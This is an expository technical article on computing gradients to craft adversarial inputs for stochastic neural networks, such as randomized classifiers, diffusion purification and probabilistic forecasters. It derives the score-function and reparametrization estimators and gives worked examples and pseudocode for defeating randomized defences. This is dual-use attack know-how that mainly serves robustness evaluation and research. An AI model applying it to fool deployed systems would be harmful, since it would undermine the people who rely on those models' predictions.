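# Estimating gradients by sampling to find adversarial inputs for stochastic neural networks

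## Random neural networks, adversarial inputs and the gradient an attacker needs

An adversarial input is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network err. In 2013, computer-vision researchers described how changing a photograph's pixels by less than the eye notices can make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. To find such a change, an attacker usually computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, which is the rate at which the error changes as each pixel changes, and then adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the error.

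Many neural networks are stochastic, meaning that the same photograph passed through twice gives two different outputs. The network may switch off some of its units at random, draw its weights from a distribution, add noise to the picture, or sample its output from probabilities it has computed. Designers add this randomness to measure uncertainty, to get a range of possible futures from a forecasting model, and sometimes to make the gradient less useful to an attacker. An attacker needs the gradient of an expectation over all the possible random draws, but can almost never calculate it exactly and has to estimate it from samples. The two most common estimators are the score-function estimator, which uses the gradient of the log-probability of the sampled value, and the reparametrization estimator, which differentiates the sample itself.

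### A prediction that is an average

Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, write a random classifier as a function f(x, θ), where x is the input and θ collects everything random, drawn from a distribution p(θ). The prediction is the expected output E_θ[f(x, θ)], and the label is the class with the highest expected score. Since nobody can work out that expectation for a network of practical size, the user draws S values of θ and takes

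f^S(x) = (1/S) · [f(x, θ₁) + … + f(x, θ_S)].

This average is a Monte Carlo estimate. It is itself random: new draws shift it, and the boundary between the classes shifts with it.

Taking the mean is a convention that some methods don't follow. One well-known version of randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and reports the most frequent label. For forecasts of continuous quantities, the mean can be misleading. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that will either turn left immediately or wait. The average of the two paths is one no driver would take. An attacker could shift that average by changing the probabilities of the two manoeuvres without changing either path.

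### The search, and one step of it

Finding an adversarial input is an optimization problem with a limit on the size of the change:

maximize L(E_θ[f(x+δ, θ)], y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, y is the true label and L is a loss. The loss is commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation. In work on images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel, and a usual limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

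The standard method is projected gradient ascent. (The literature mostly calls it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it is descent on the negative loss.) With α for the step size, one step reads

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇L)),

where Π brings the result back inside the permitted region. Take an image of two pixels, (0.50, 0.20), with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, and suppose the gradient is (−3, 0.4). Only the signs count, so the first pixel goes down by 0.02 and the second up by 0.02, giving (0.48, 0.22). If the signs stay the same, another step leads to (0.46, 0.24), which is 0.04 away from the original in each pixel, and the projection pulls it back to (0.47, 0.23). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses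 lay close together. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks were deterministic, though, so every step had the exact gradient to work with.

When the model under attack is a forecaster, the attacker's goal changes, but the limit on how much the input can change stays the same. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) considers two goals: pushing the forecast as far as possible from the original, or pulling it towards a chosen trajectory. It uses the same formula for both, with the sign switched.

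An attacker can follow the wrong gradient for a random network, because the loss of the average prediction differs from the average of the losses. Suppose two draws of θ give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that brightening one pixel lowers the first probability at a rate of 0.4 and raises the second at a rate of 0.1. The average probability, 0.5, then falls at a rate of 0.15, so the cross-entropy of the average prediction rises at 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, and brightening the pixel strengthens the attack. Averaging the two loss gradients instead gives (0.4/0.9 − 0.1/0.1)/2, about −0.28, so an attacker who follows this average darkens the pixel and improves the prediction. The sign changes because the logarithm gives great weight to a draw that the network already gets wrong. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, call the average of loss gradients the weaker attack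 for the usual convex losses. The two gradients agree when the loss is linear in the network's outputs, as Däubener and Fischer point out.

Expectation over transformation averages input gradients over several random draws at each step of an attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) made it the usual way to attack randomized defences.

### Where the randomness enters

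What an attacker can do with a sample depends on whether the input affects the distribution behind it. Often it does not. A network with random weights draws them from a distribution that training has already settled, dropout switches units off with a constant probability, and a randomized defence may resize the picture to a size picked from a set range or add Gaussian noise of constant strength. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) sorts such defences by whether the noise sits in the input, the intermediate features or the parameters. For the attacker's calculus the location hardly matters. Because p(θ) stays put when x moves, the gradient passes inside the expectation,

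∇E_θ[f(x, θ)] = E_θ[∇f(x, θ)],

provided f is reasonably smooth. The attacker draws θ, differentiates the network as if it were deterministic, and averages.

This method fails for a forecaster that samples its own outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) attacks networks that read a series of past values and compute a mean and a spread for the next one. The network draws a value from the resulting Gaussian, feeds it back as if it were an observation, and repeats this to the end of the forecast. The attacker wants to move the expected value of a statistic χ(y) of the sampled path y, such as the return after ten days. The input affects χ(y) only through the distribution of y, so differentiating χ(y) with respect to the input while holding the sampled path fixed gives zero.

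Some networks contain units that switch on or off at random, with a probability computed from the input. These units cause the same problem, because a sampled 0 or 1 has no useful derivative. According to *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026), the score-function estimator works for both discrete and continuous variables, but its variance can be high.

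An attack can succeed with an inexact gradient. Stochastic activation pruning, a defence from 2018, resembles dropout, but the probability of dropping a unit depends on the size of its activation and hence on the input. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by summing ten ordinary gradients at each step, which leaves out the input's effect on the dropping probabilities. The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

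Attackers also add their own noise. Mądry and colleagues, for example, start their attacks from random points. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can estimate the gradient at x from the outputs for randomly perturbed inputs. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists this kind of black box among the reasons why gradients of expectations are hard to compute. The attacker chooses the distribution of the perturbations and so knows its density exactly, whatever happens inside the network, which may itself be deterministic.

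The smallest model in which the input governs the sampling is a forecaster that makes a single prediction:

y = μ(x+δ) + ση.

The input x is one number, such as the latest value of a series, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The network computes the mean μ, σ is a constant spread, and η is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The forecasters that Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked repeat this step many times, with a σ that also varies with the input. If the statistic is y itself, its expected value is μ(x+δ), and the gradient the attacker needs is the slope μ′(x+δ). Any estimator can be checked against this slope.

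### Two meanings of "Bayesian"

Feng and colleagues, like most of the literature on robustness, use "Bayesian neural network" to mean a network with random weights. The designer chooses a prior distribution over the weights and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. The network's prediction, called the posterior predictive distribution, averages over that posterior. Exact inference is infeasible for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it. Many regard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, as the gold standard, but in practice it can handle only a few hundred thousand parameters. Dropout is a substitute that needs less computation. The one-step forecaster would be Bayesian in this sense if its mean were μ(u) = wu, with the slope w drawn from a posterior. Perturbing the input u would not change the distribution of w.

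Dang-Nhu and colleagues keep the weights at their trained values and use "Bayesian setting" to mean conditioning on an observation. They consider the distribution of the outputs given some fact about those outputs, for instance that the tenth value is at least 3. A network can be Bayesian in this sense without having a distribution over its weights, and vice versa. Traders need such conditional quantities to price barrier options, contracts that take effect or lapse depending on whether a price crosses a set level. If the one-step forecaster has μ = 0 and σ = 1, the expected forecast is 0, but the expected forecast given that y is at least 0 is about 0.80. Perturbing the input changes how many of the samples meet the condition, and the gradient has to include that effect.

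### Bias and variance of a gradient estimate

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over many repetitions and the true value, and an estimate with zero bias is called unbiased. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N but does not change the bias.

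Suppose the one-step forecaster has μ(u) = u² and σ = 0.1, and the attacker is at u = 1, where the true slope is 2. The attacker can estimate this slope crudely by sampling one forecast at 1 and another at 1 + h, and dividing the difference by h. The curvature of μ biases the estimate upward by exactly h, and the noise in the two forecasts gives it a standard deviation of √2 · σ/h.

| Gap h | Mean of the estimate | Bias | Standard deviation, one pair | Standard deviation, 100 pairs |
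|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 14 | 1.4 |

With a gap of 0.01, the estimate is nearly unbiased, but a single pair gets the sign of the slope wrong about 44% of the time. This makes it nearly useless for projected gradient ascent, which uses only the sign. Averaging a hundred pairs reduces the error rate to about 8%. With a gap of 1, the estimates vary little, but they center on 3 instead of the true slope of 2, and using more pairs doesn't correct this.

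An attacker who controls η can use the same draw of η in both forecasts. The noise then cancels in the subtraction, so every pair with a gap of 0.1 gives exactly 2.1. The reparametrization estimator uses the same idea.

Mohamed and colleagues prefer unbiased estimators because they help guarantee that stochastic optimization converges, and low-variance ones because they allow larger and therefore fewer steps. The guarantee does not directly apply to steps that use only the gradient's sign, because an unbiased estimate with skewed noise can have the wrong sign more often than the right one. To fix this, the attacker has to average estimates before taking the sign.

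### Why a noisy gradient can make a weak network look robust

Researchers report robustness as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a stated size. A weak attack can make this figure too high. If the gradient is mostly noise, the perturbation doesn't move consistently towards a misclassification, so the network keeps its accuracy even though adversarial inputs of the stated size may exist.

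In the classic case, from 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. The defence had kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, against the strongest attack its designers tried, which optimized over a small, fixed set of resizing patterns. Athalye and colleagues instead drew fresh patterns at each step and averaged over them. This reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

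Evaluations of diffusion purification still run into this problem. The method adds noise to an image, then cleans it with a diffusion model (a generator trained to remove noise) before classification. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured such a defence on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It kept 71.9% accuracy against plain projected gradient ascent, 59.3% when the attack averaged over random draws, and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random numbers. They treat the last figure as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to randomness.

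Poor gradients can also come from approximation. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a purification defence whose published robust accuracy of 70.64% had been measured with an approximate gradient through the long chain of denoising steps. They computed the exact gradient by storing the intermediate images and recomputing each step on the way back, and averaged it over 20 draws. Accuracy fell to 45.69%, or to 42.75% when the defence averaged 50 purifications per image. The exact gradient may not account for the whole drop, because the published figure came from an earlier attack. Still, averaging more draws would not have corrected an approximation that errs in a consistent direction.

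How much of the remaining accuracy is illusory depends on what the attacker is allowed to know. Athalye and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the distribution of the random numbers but not their values at test time, whereas the 23.7% that Liu and Wei report requires an attacker who knows the values. A defender who can keep the draws secret therefore gets some real protection, but probably less than the full difference between 59.3% and 23.7%, because Liu and Wei expect an attack that averages over many more draws to come closer to 23.7%.

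## Deriving the score-function and reparametrization estimators

Let p(y; x) be the probability density of a network's sampled output y when the input is x, and let χ(y) be the statistic that the attacker wants to change. The expected value of χ is the integral of p(y; x)χ(y) over y, which depends on x only through the density. The attacker can differentiate the density, which leads to the score-function estimator, or rewrite the sampling so that x appears inside χ, which leads to the reparametrization estimator. Every ∇ below is a gradient with respect to x.

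### Differentiating the density

The score-function estimator takes three steps:

∇E[χ(y)] = ∇∫ p(y; x) χ(y) dy

= ∫ χ(y) ∇p(y; x) dy (moving the derivative inside the integral)

= ∫ p(y; x) χ(y) ∇log p(y; x) dy (because ∇log p = ∇p/p)

= E[χ(y) ∇log p(y; x)].

The second form of the integral cannot be estimated directly by sampling, because the gradient of a density is not a density. Writing ∇p as p∇log p turns the integral into an average over the network's outputs. The attacker draws N outputs, multiplies the statistic's value for each by ∇log p at that output, and averages the products. The vector ∇log p, called the score, gives the rate at which an output's log-probability changes as the input changes. Mohamed and colleagues show that the gradient equals the covariance between the statistic and the score. If outputs with a large χ tend to become more likely when a pixel is brightened,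 brightening that pixel raises the expected statistic.

The statistic χ(y) does not need a derivative, so it can be the answer to a yes-or-no question or the output of a trading simulator whose code the attacker has never read. The density p(y; x) must be continuously differentiable in the input x, and the product χ(y)p(y; x) must have a finite integral. Some integrable function of y must also bound the size of χ(y)∇p(y; x) for all inputs near x, so that the derivative can move inside the integral. Mohamed and colleagues consider these conditions usually met in machine learning.

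The score-function estimator can fail when the input determines which outputs are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the standard example of an output distributed uniformly between 0 and a bound b. The mean is b/2, so its derivative with respect to b is 1/2. The density is 1/b and its score is −1/b, so the score-function estimator averages to −1/2. The estimator omits the outputs that become possible as b increases, because they had zero probability before. If a forecaster's input sets such a bound, an attacker using this estimator would push the input in exactly the wrong direction, and more samples would reduce the variance without correcting the sign.

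Because the density always integrates to 1, the score averages to zero:

E[∇log p(y; x)] = ∫ ∇p(y; x) dy = ∇1 = 0.

The attacker can therefore subtract any constant baseline β from the statistic and use (χ(y) − β)∇log p(y; x) without changing the mean.

For the earlier one-step forecaster y = μ(u) + ση, with μ(u) = u², σ = 0.1 and u = 1, the true slope is 2. The log-density is −(y − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to u is (y − μ)μ′/σ² = ημ′/σ = 20η. A draw of η = 1 gives y = 1.1 and an estimate of 1.1 × 20 = 22. A draw of η = −1 gives y = 0.9 and an estimate of 0.9 × −20 = −18. The two estimates average to the true slope, but each is off by 20. Subtracting a baseline of 1 from y changes them to 0.1 × 20 = 2 and −0.1 × −20 = 2.

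### Differentiating the sample

A computer that draws from a Gaussian usually draws standard noise η first, then scales and shifts it. In general, y = g(η; x), where g is a deterministic function, the sampling path, and the distribution of η does not involve x. An average over y is then the same as an average over η, a fact that statisticians call the law of the unconscious statistician. The reparametrization estimator follows directly:

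∇E[χ(y)] = ∇∫ p(η) χ(g(η; x)) dη

= ∫ p(η) ∇χ(g(η; x)) dη (moving the derivative inside the integral)

= E[χ′(y) ∇g(η; x)] (by the chain rule).

For the one-step forecaster with χ(y) = y, the derivative of μ(u) + ση with η held constant is μ′(u), so every draw gives exactly 2. Because the estimator uses no density, it also works when the attacker can run the sampling path but cannot write down the distribution it produces.

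We now need a path that is differentiable in the input and a statistic that is differentiable in the output, though kinks are harmless. For example, the payoff of a call option, max(y − K, 0), has no derivative at y = K, but a continuous output almost never lands there. The derivative is 0 below K and 1 above it, so its average is the probability that y exceeds K, which is the correct slope of the expected payoff with respect to μ.

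The reparametrization estimator can fail when the statistic has a jump. Suppose the statistic is 1 when y is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so that its expected value is the probability of a positive return. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this probability rises with μ at a rate of 0.399, the height of the normal density at its centre. But the statistic is flat on both sides of the jump, so its derivative is zero for every sample and the reparametrization estimator gives zero. It misses the effect of outputs crossing the jump, which accounts for the entire gradient. The score-function estimator averages to 0.399 here.

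The statistic must be continuous, and differentiable almost everywhere. In ordinary cases, a limit on its steepness (a Lipschitz constant) is enough to justify moving the derivative inside the integral. This limit also bounds the variance.

### Noise with a fixed distribution

The two derivations are special cases of one formula. Suppose the input affects both the distribution of the random quantity θ and what the network does with it. The product rule then gives

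∇E_θ[f(x, θ)] = E_θ[∇f(x, θ)] + E_θ[f(x, θ) ∇log p(θ; x)],

where the first gradient holds θ constant. If p(θ) does not depend on x, the score ∇log p is zero for every draw, and the second term vanishes altogether. What remains is

∇E_θ[f(x, θ)] ≈ (1/S) · [∇f(x, θ₁) + … + ∇f(x, θ_S)],

which is expectation over transformation. When a classifier applies a random transformation to its input, as in the defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked, the attacker differentiates through the transformation as well as the network. For random cropping and resizing this is easy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that cropping is only indexing and rescaling is linear.

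When Athalye and colleagues attacked stochastic activation pruning, they left out the second term of the general formula, so their gradient was biased.

Reparametrization replaces a random quantity whose distribution depends on the input with noise whose distribution does not, which moves the entire gradient into the first term of the formula. An attack on a Gaussian forecaster is then expectation over transformation, with η in the role of θ.

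### The recurrent forecaster

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attack a forecaster built on an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. After reading the perturbed past values x + δ, the network is in state h₁. It then repeats two operations to the end of the forecast:

y_i = μ(h_i) + η_i σ(h_i), h_{i+1} = h(h_i, y_i).

The density of a whole path is the product of the densities of its steps, so its logarithm is a sum, and for a Gaussian the score is

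∇log q(y | x+δ) = Σ_i [η_i ∇μ(h_i) + (η_i² − 1) ∇σ(h_i)] / σ(h_i).

In the score-function estimator, the attacker holds the sampled path y constant. The perturbation can still change the hidden states, and therefore the mean and spread at each step, but the values fed back into the network don't change. The statistic only multiplies the sum, so every step in the path gets the same multiplier, including steps that had no influence on the statistic.

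In the reparametrization estimator, the attacker holds η₁, η₂ and so on constant and lets the path move:

∇y_i = ∇μ(h_i) + η_i ∇σ(h_i).

Here the perturbation changes h_i both through the earlier hidden states and through the value y_{i−1} that is fed back in. The gradient of the statistic then sums the resulting changes in the y_i, each weighted by how much χ depends on that y_i.

A two-step forecaster without a hidden state shows the difference between the estimators. Let y₁ = au + ση₁ and y₂ = ay₁ + ση₂, and let the statistic be y₂, whose mean a²u has slope a² in u. Reparametrization differentiates y₂ = a²u + aση₁ + ση₂ and gets a² for every draw, with one factor of a from each step. The score-function estimator holds the sampled y₁ fixed, so the second step, whose mean is ay₁, contributes nothing. The first step contributes aη₁/σ, and the estimate is y₂ · aη₁/σ. This also averages to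 a², but the second factor of a comes from the correlation between y₂ and η₁, which the attacker can detect only by averaging over many paths.

Dang-Nhu and colleagues minimize ‖δ‖ + c · φ(E[χ(y)], t) rather than maximizing the statistic directly. Here t is a target value and φ is a distance, and they run the attack with several values of c to find a perturbation within the limit ε. By the chain rule, the gradient of φ is φ′ times the gradient of E[χ(y)]. If φ is the squared distance, the attacker multiplies the gradient estimate by 2(m − t), where m is the average of the statistic over the sampled paths. Using the same paths for m and the gradient estimate introduces a small bias, equal to twice their covariance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This bias matters little when the forecast is far from the target, because m − t then has a clear sign and, as a single number, only rescales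 the gradient.

The step-by-step formula works for any distribution that has a location and a scale, such as the Laplace and logistic distributions. It fails for the negative binomial distribution, which forecasters commonly use for counts such as units sold, because a count cannot change smoothly with the input. Dang-Nhu and colleagues do not consider mixtures.

### Mixtures

A mixture density is a weighted sum of simpler densities. For example, a forecaster might put weight 1 − v on an outcome near 0 and weight v on an outcome near 1. The natural way to sample from a mixture is to pick a component at random and then draw from that component, but the pick is discrete and has no derivative. If the components are reparametrizable, the attacker can instead compute the statistic once for each component and take the weighted sum. In a forecast of 24 steps with three components each, however,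 this requires computing the statistic for 3²⁴ combinations of components, about 280 billion.

Figurnov, Mohamed and Mnih (2018), in *Implicit Reparameterization Gradients*, avoid both the discrete pick and the branching. Let F(y; x) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability that the output is at most y. If y is a random draw, then F(y; x) is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the input, so it can serve as the noise. Holding it constant while x changes gives

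p(y; x) · dy/dx + ∂F/∂x = 0, and so dy/dx = −(∂F/∂x) / p(y; x).

The attacker can sample y by any method and compute this derivative afterwards. For a Gaussian with mean μ, ∂F/∂μ is −p, so the formula gives dy/dμ = 1, as it should. For a mixture, F is the weighted sum of the components' distribution functions. The method requires F to be strictly increasing and continuously differentiable, and its gradient estimate is unbiased up to numerical error. That error can be small even where F has no closed formula. For the gamma distribution, Figurnov and colleagues differentiated the code that computes F and got a mean absolute error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻³ with finite differences.

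The reparametrization estimator is unbiased, but it can still be inaccurate for some mixtures. Suppose both components have a standard deviation of 0.1, v is 0.5, and the input affects only v. The mean of the output is v, so the true slope is 1. For a sample at 0.5, midway between the components, the density is about 0.000015 and dy/dv is about 67,000. Samples between 0.3 and 0.7 account for 40% of the gradient, but only about one draw in 740 falls there, so an attacker who uses 100 samples will probably have none. The score-function estimate is close to 0 for samples from the first component and close to 2 for samples from the second. Reparametrization is usually considered the more accurate method, but it can be less accurate for mixtures whose weights depend on the input.

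### On–off units

Let b be a random unit that equals 1 with probability p(x) and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the network computes f(b), the expected value is (1 − p)f(0) + pf(1), and its derivative with respect to p is f(1) − f(0). The score-function estimator is unbiased here. With a single unit, the attacker can also compute f(0) and f(1) and subtract, but with n units there are 2ⁿ cases.

A continuous relaxation replaces b by a number between 0 and 1:

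z = sigmoid((log(p/(1 − p)) + log(U/(1 − U))) / τ),

where U is uniform noise and τ is a temperature. This is the Concrete distribution for two outcomes, one of those that Figurnov and colleagues list as suitable for ordinary reparametrization. The gradient is unbiased for the relaxed network, which isn't the network under attack. As τ falls towards zero, z approaches a true 0 or 1 and the bias disappears, but then nearly all samples have a derivative close to zero and a few have very large ones.

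A straight-through gradient keeps the real 0 or 1 when computing the output and pretends, when differentiating, that b was equal to p. The estimate is f′(b), whatever f does between 0 and 1. The bias of both substitutes is easy to calculate for f(b) = (b − 0.45)², whose true slope is 0.3025 − 0.2025 = 0.1 at every p:

| Probability p | True slope | Score function, mean | Straight-through, mean | Relaxation at τ = 1, mean |
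|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.32 |

At p = 0.2 both substitutes have the wrong sign, so projected gradient ascent would step the wrong way. This example is deliberately unfavourable, since f(0) and f(1) are nearly equal and the curve dips between them. When f is close to a straight line, both substitutes are nearly right.

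Athalye and colleagues used straight-through gradients for a different purpose. Some defences clean an image with a function g that has no useful derivative but leaves the image almost unchanged. To attack these defences, they run g as usual in the forward pass and treat it as the identity when differentiating. Their general method, backward pass differentiable approximation, replaces a layer that has no useful derivative with a similar differentiable function, but only in the backward pass. When they also replaced the layer in the forward pass, the attack was either useless or many times less effective. The method needed more iterations than an attack with exact gradients would, because each step is slightly inaccurate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends the same approximation within expectation over transformation when the random transformation is discrete.

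### Statistics that jump

For the probability that y is at least 0, the easiest fix is to replace the jump with a smooth ramp. If the ramp is a normal distribution function with a width of 0.5, the slope in the earlier example becomes 0.357 instead of 0.399, a bias of about 11%. A narrower ramp reduces the bias, but fewer samples fall on it.

Smoothing can be unbiased, as Mohamed and colleagues note. If the statistic is whether the last value of a forecast exceeds K, the attacker can sample every step but the last and calculate the probability of exceeding K exactly, as Φ((μ(h_T) − K)/σ(h_T)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and T is the last step. This expression has the correct mean and no jump, so reparametrization applies. The method is less straightforward for a barrier option, whose value depends on whether the price crossed K at any step.

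Mohamed and colleagues also describe a third unbiased estimator, the measure-valued derivative, which uses the difference between the statistic's values on two samples. For the mean of a Gaussian, one sample lies above the mean and the other below, and the difference is multiplied by 1/(σ√(2π)). In the example with μ = 0 and σ = 1, the statistic is 1 for the upper sample and 0 for the lower, so every pair gives 0.399. The method needs two evaluations for each parameter of the distribution. A 24-step forecast with a mean and a spread at each step would need 96 evaluations for each path, which explains why few people use it for long sequences.

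### The loss of the average and the average of the losses

For a classifier with a cross-entropy loss and S draws that give the true label probabilities p₁ to p_S, the gradient of the loss of the average is

−(∇p₁ + … + ∇p_S) / (p₁ + … + p_S).

Because ∇p_s = p_s ∇log p_s, this is a weighted average of the individual loss gradients. Draw s has weight p_s/(p₁ + … + p_S). If two draws give the true label probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, their weights are 0.989 and 0.011. Averaging the losses instead would give each a weight of one half.

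The contrast is sharper at the level of the logit, the raw score that the network computes for a label before converting scores to probabilities. The loss of one draw has a slope of −(1 − p_s) with respect to the true label's logit, which is −0.1 for the first draw and −0.99 for the second. After weighting, the first draw, which is still right, contributes about nine times as much as the second to the gradient of the loss of the average, while the second, which is already wrong, contributes about ten times as much as the first to the gradient of the average of the losses.

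Feng and colleagues don't prove that averaging the losses gives the weaker attack, and the convexity they mention supports this claim less than it seems to. For a convex loss, the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the average. An attacker who maximizes the average of the losses is therefore maximizing an upper bound on the loss of the average, and the bound can rise while the loss of the average falls.

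This can happen even with a perfect search. For example, suppose there are two classes and two equally likely draws, with true-label probabilities of 0.9 − 0.4δ and 0.12 + 0.1δ, where δ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The average of the losses is largest at δ = −0.2, where it is 1.16, compared with 1.08 at δ = 0.2. But at δ = −0.2 the averaged probability is 0.54, so the classifier is still correct. The loss of the averaged probability is largest at δ = 0.2, where that probability is 0.48 and the classifier is wrong.

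With two classes, the argument for the loss of the average doesn't need convexity. The classifier errs exactly when the averaged probability of the true label is below one half, so if any allowed perturbation fools it, the one with the highest loss does. The argument is weaker with three or more classes, because the highest cross-entropy need not mean an error. An input with a true-label probability of 0.34 is classified correctly if the two rivals have 0.33 each, while one with 0.45 is misclassified if a single rival has 0.55. The margin loss, which is the highest rival probability minus that of the true label, avoids this problem. For a fixed rival class it is linear, as Däubener and Fischer note, so the loss of the average equals the average loss.

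The other weakness is that real attacks search locally. If the draw that still classifies the input correctly has a misleading slope near the starting point, following the average of the losses could lead to an error by luck. The re-evaluation by Feng and colleagues doesn't show how often either case occurs, because they corrected several other faults in the earlier attacks along with the averaging. The claim is probably right as a default, but the size of the effect on real networks is unclear.

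The literature uses the name "expectation over transformation" for both versions. Athalye and colleagues define it for the expected output of the classifier. *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) attributes its attack to them but averages the gradients of the losses. The difference disappears when S = 1, since a single draw has a weight of 1. An attacker who takes one fresh draw per step and relies on many steps for the averaging therefore follows the gradient of the average loss, whichever formula the code was meant to implement.

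*Stochastic Security* (2020) averages logits in both its defence and its attack. Averaging logits instead of probabilities can change the predicted label. Suppose that in a two-class problem, three draws give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The average probability is 0.60, so the prediction is correct. Averaging the logits and then converting to a probability gives 0.48, so the prediction is wrong. The attacker should therefore average the same quantity as the defender.

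### Code, memory and software

For the recurrent forecaster, the reparametrization estimator is the ordinary sampling loop with the gradient left on:

```
h = encode(x + delta)
for i in 1..T:
    y[i] = mu(h) + sigma(h) * standard_normal()
    h = step(h, y[i])
loss = chi(y)
```

The score-function estimator needs a surrogate loss, an expression whose value is meaningless but whose gradient is the estimate:

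```
h = encode(x + delta)
logq = 0
for i in 1..T:
    y[i] = stop_gradient(mu(h) + sigma(h) * standard_normal())
    logq = logq + log_density(y[i], mu(h), sigma(h))
    h = step(h, y[i])
loss = stop_gradient(chi(y) - baseline) * logq
```

In both cases the attacker averages the loss over N paths and differentiates with respect to delta. The function stop_gradient returns its argument unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when differentiating.

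The first stop_gradient is easy to leave out. Without it, the software also differentiates through y[i], and since (y[i] − μ)/σ is the noise, the log-density no longer depends on μ. For a forecaster with a constant spread, the gradient is then exactly zero, so the network looks perfectly robust, and the program reports no error. Van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije (2021), in *Storchastic*, warn that people often implement such surrogate losses incorrectly, which can bias the gradient.

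According to Mohamed and colleagues, the two estimators take the same order of compute, proportional to the number of samples. Their memory use can differ. With either estimator, backpropagation through a recurrent network stores the intermediate values of every step for every path. If the forecaster is a transformer, which can process a whole known sequence at once, the score-function attacker can first sample the path without storing intermediate values for backpropagation, then compute all the log-densities in a single pass. This doesn't work with reparametrization, because the gradient has to pass back through each sampled value to the step that produced it. The attacker can save memory by storing only some of the states and recomputing the rest, as Du and colleagues did for diffusion purification, but has to reuse the same noise when recomputing.

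PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has two functions for sampling from probability distributions. The function rsample keeps the sampling path differentiable and exists only for distributions that allow it, while sample blocks the gradient. An attacker who differentiates a forecast made with sample will usually get an error message. But if the statistic being differentiated also depends directly on the input, the code can run without an error and return a wrong gradient. Suppose the forecast price is y = x + ση, where x is the last observed price, and the statistic is the return y/x − 1. The expected return is zero for every x, so the true gradient is zero. With sample, PyTorch treats y as a constant and differentiates only the x in the denominator, which gives an average gradient of −1/x.

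Storchastic, a PyTorch library by van Krieken and colleagues, lets the user choose an estimator for each sampling step and builds the surrogate loss automatically. If a forecaster picks a mixture component and then draws from a Gaussian, an attacker could use the score function for the pick and reparametrization for the draw.

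## Variance of the two estimators in cases that can be solved exactly

An attacker's choice of estimator and number of samples depends on the variance of the estimate from a single sample. For a forecast y = μ + ση, we can calculate this variance by hand. We only need to consider the gradient with respect to μ, because multiplying it by ∇μ(x), which backpropagation computes exactly, gives the gradient with respect to the input.

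### One Gaussian forecast

Let the statistic be the forecast y itself, so that the true gradient is 1. As before, the reparametrization estimate is the same for every draw, here 1, so its variance is 0. The score is η/σ, so the score-function estimate is

(μ + ση) · η/σ = (μ/σ)η + η².

The first term averages 0 and the second averages 1, so their sum averages 1, the correct gradient. The first term has variance μ²/σ², and the second has variance 2 because η⁴ averages 3. The terms are uncorrelated because η³ averages 0, so the total variance is μ²/σ² + 2.

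With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, the variance is 102. The average of 50 samples has a standard error of √(102/50), about 1.43, while the true gradient is 1, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 24% of the time. Subtracting a baseline of μ removes the first term, which reduces the variance to 2 and the standard error to 0.2. The estimate is then an average of squares, so its sign is never wrong.

The term μ²/σ² depends on where zero falls on the forecast's scale, not on how hard it is to change the forecast. If a share price has a forecast mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1, the score-function estimate has a variance of 10,002. Writing the same forecast as a change from a price of 100 reduces the variance to 2. The reparametrization estimate is the same in both cases.

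In practice σ usually depends on the input too. If μ and σ have derivatives μ′ and σ′ with respect to the input, the reparametrization estimate is μ′ + ησ′, with variance σ′². The score-function estimate with baseline μ has variance 2μ′² + 10σ′², which is at least ten times as large.

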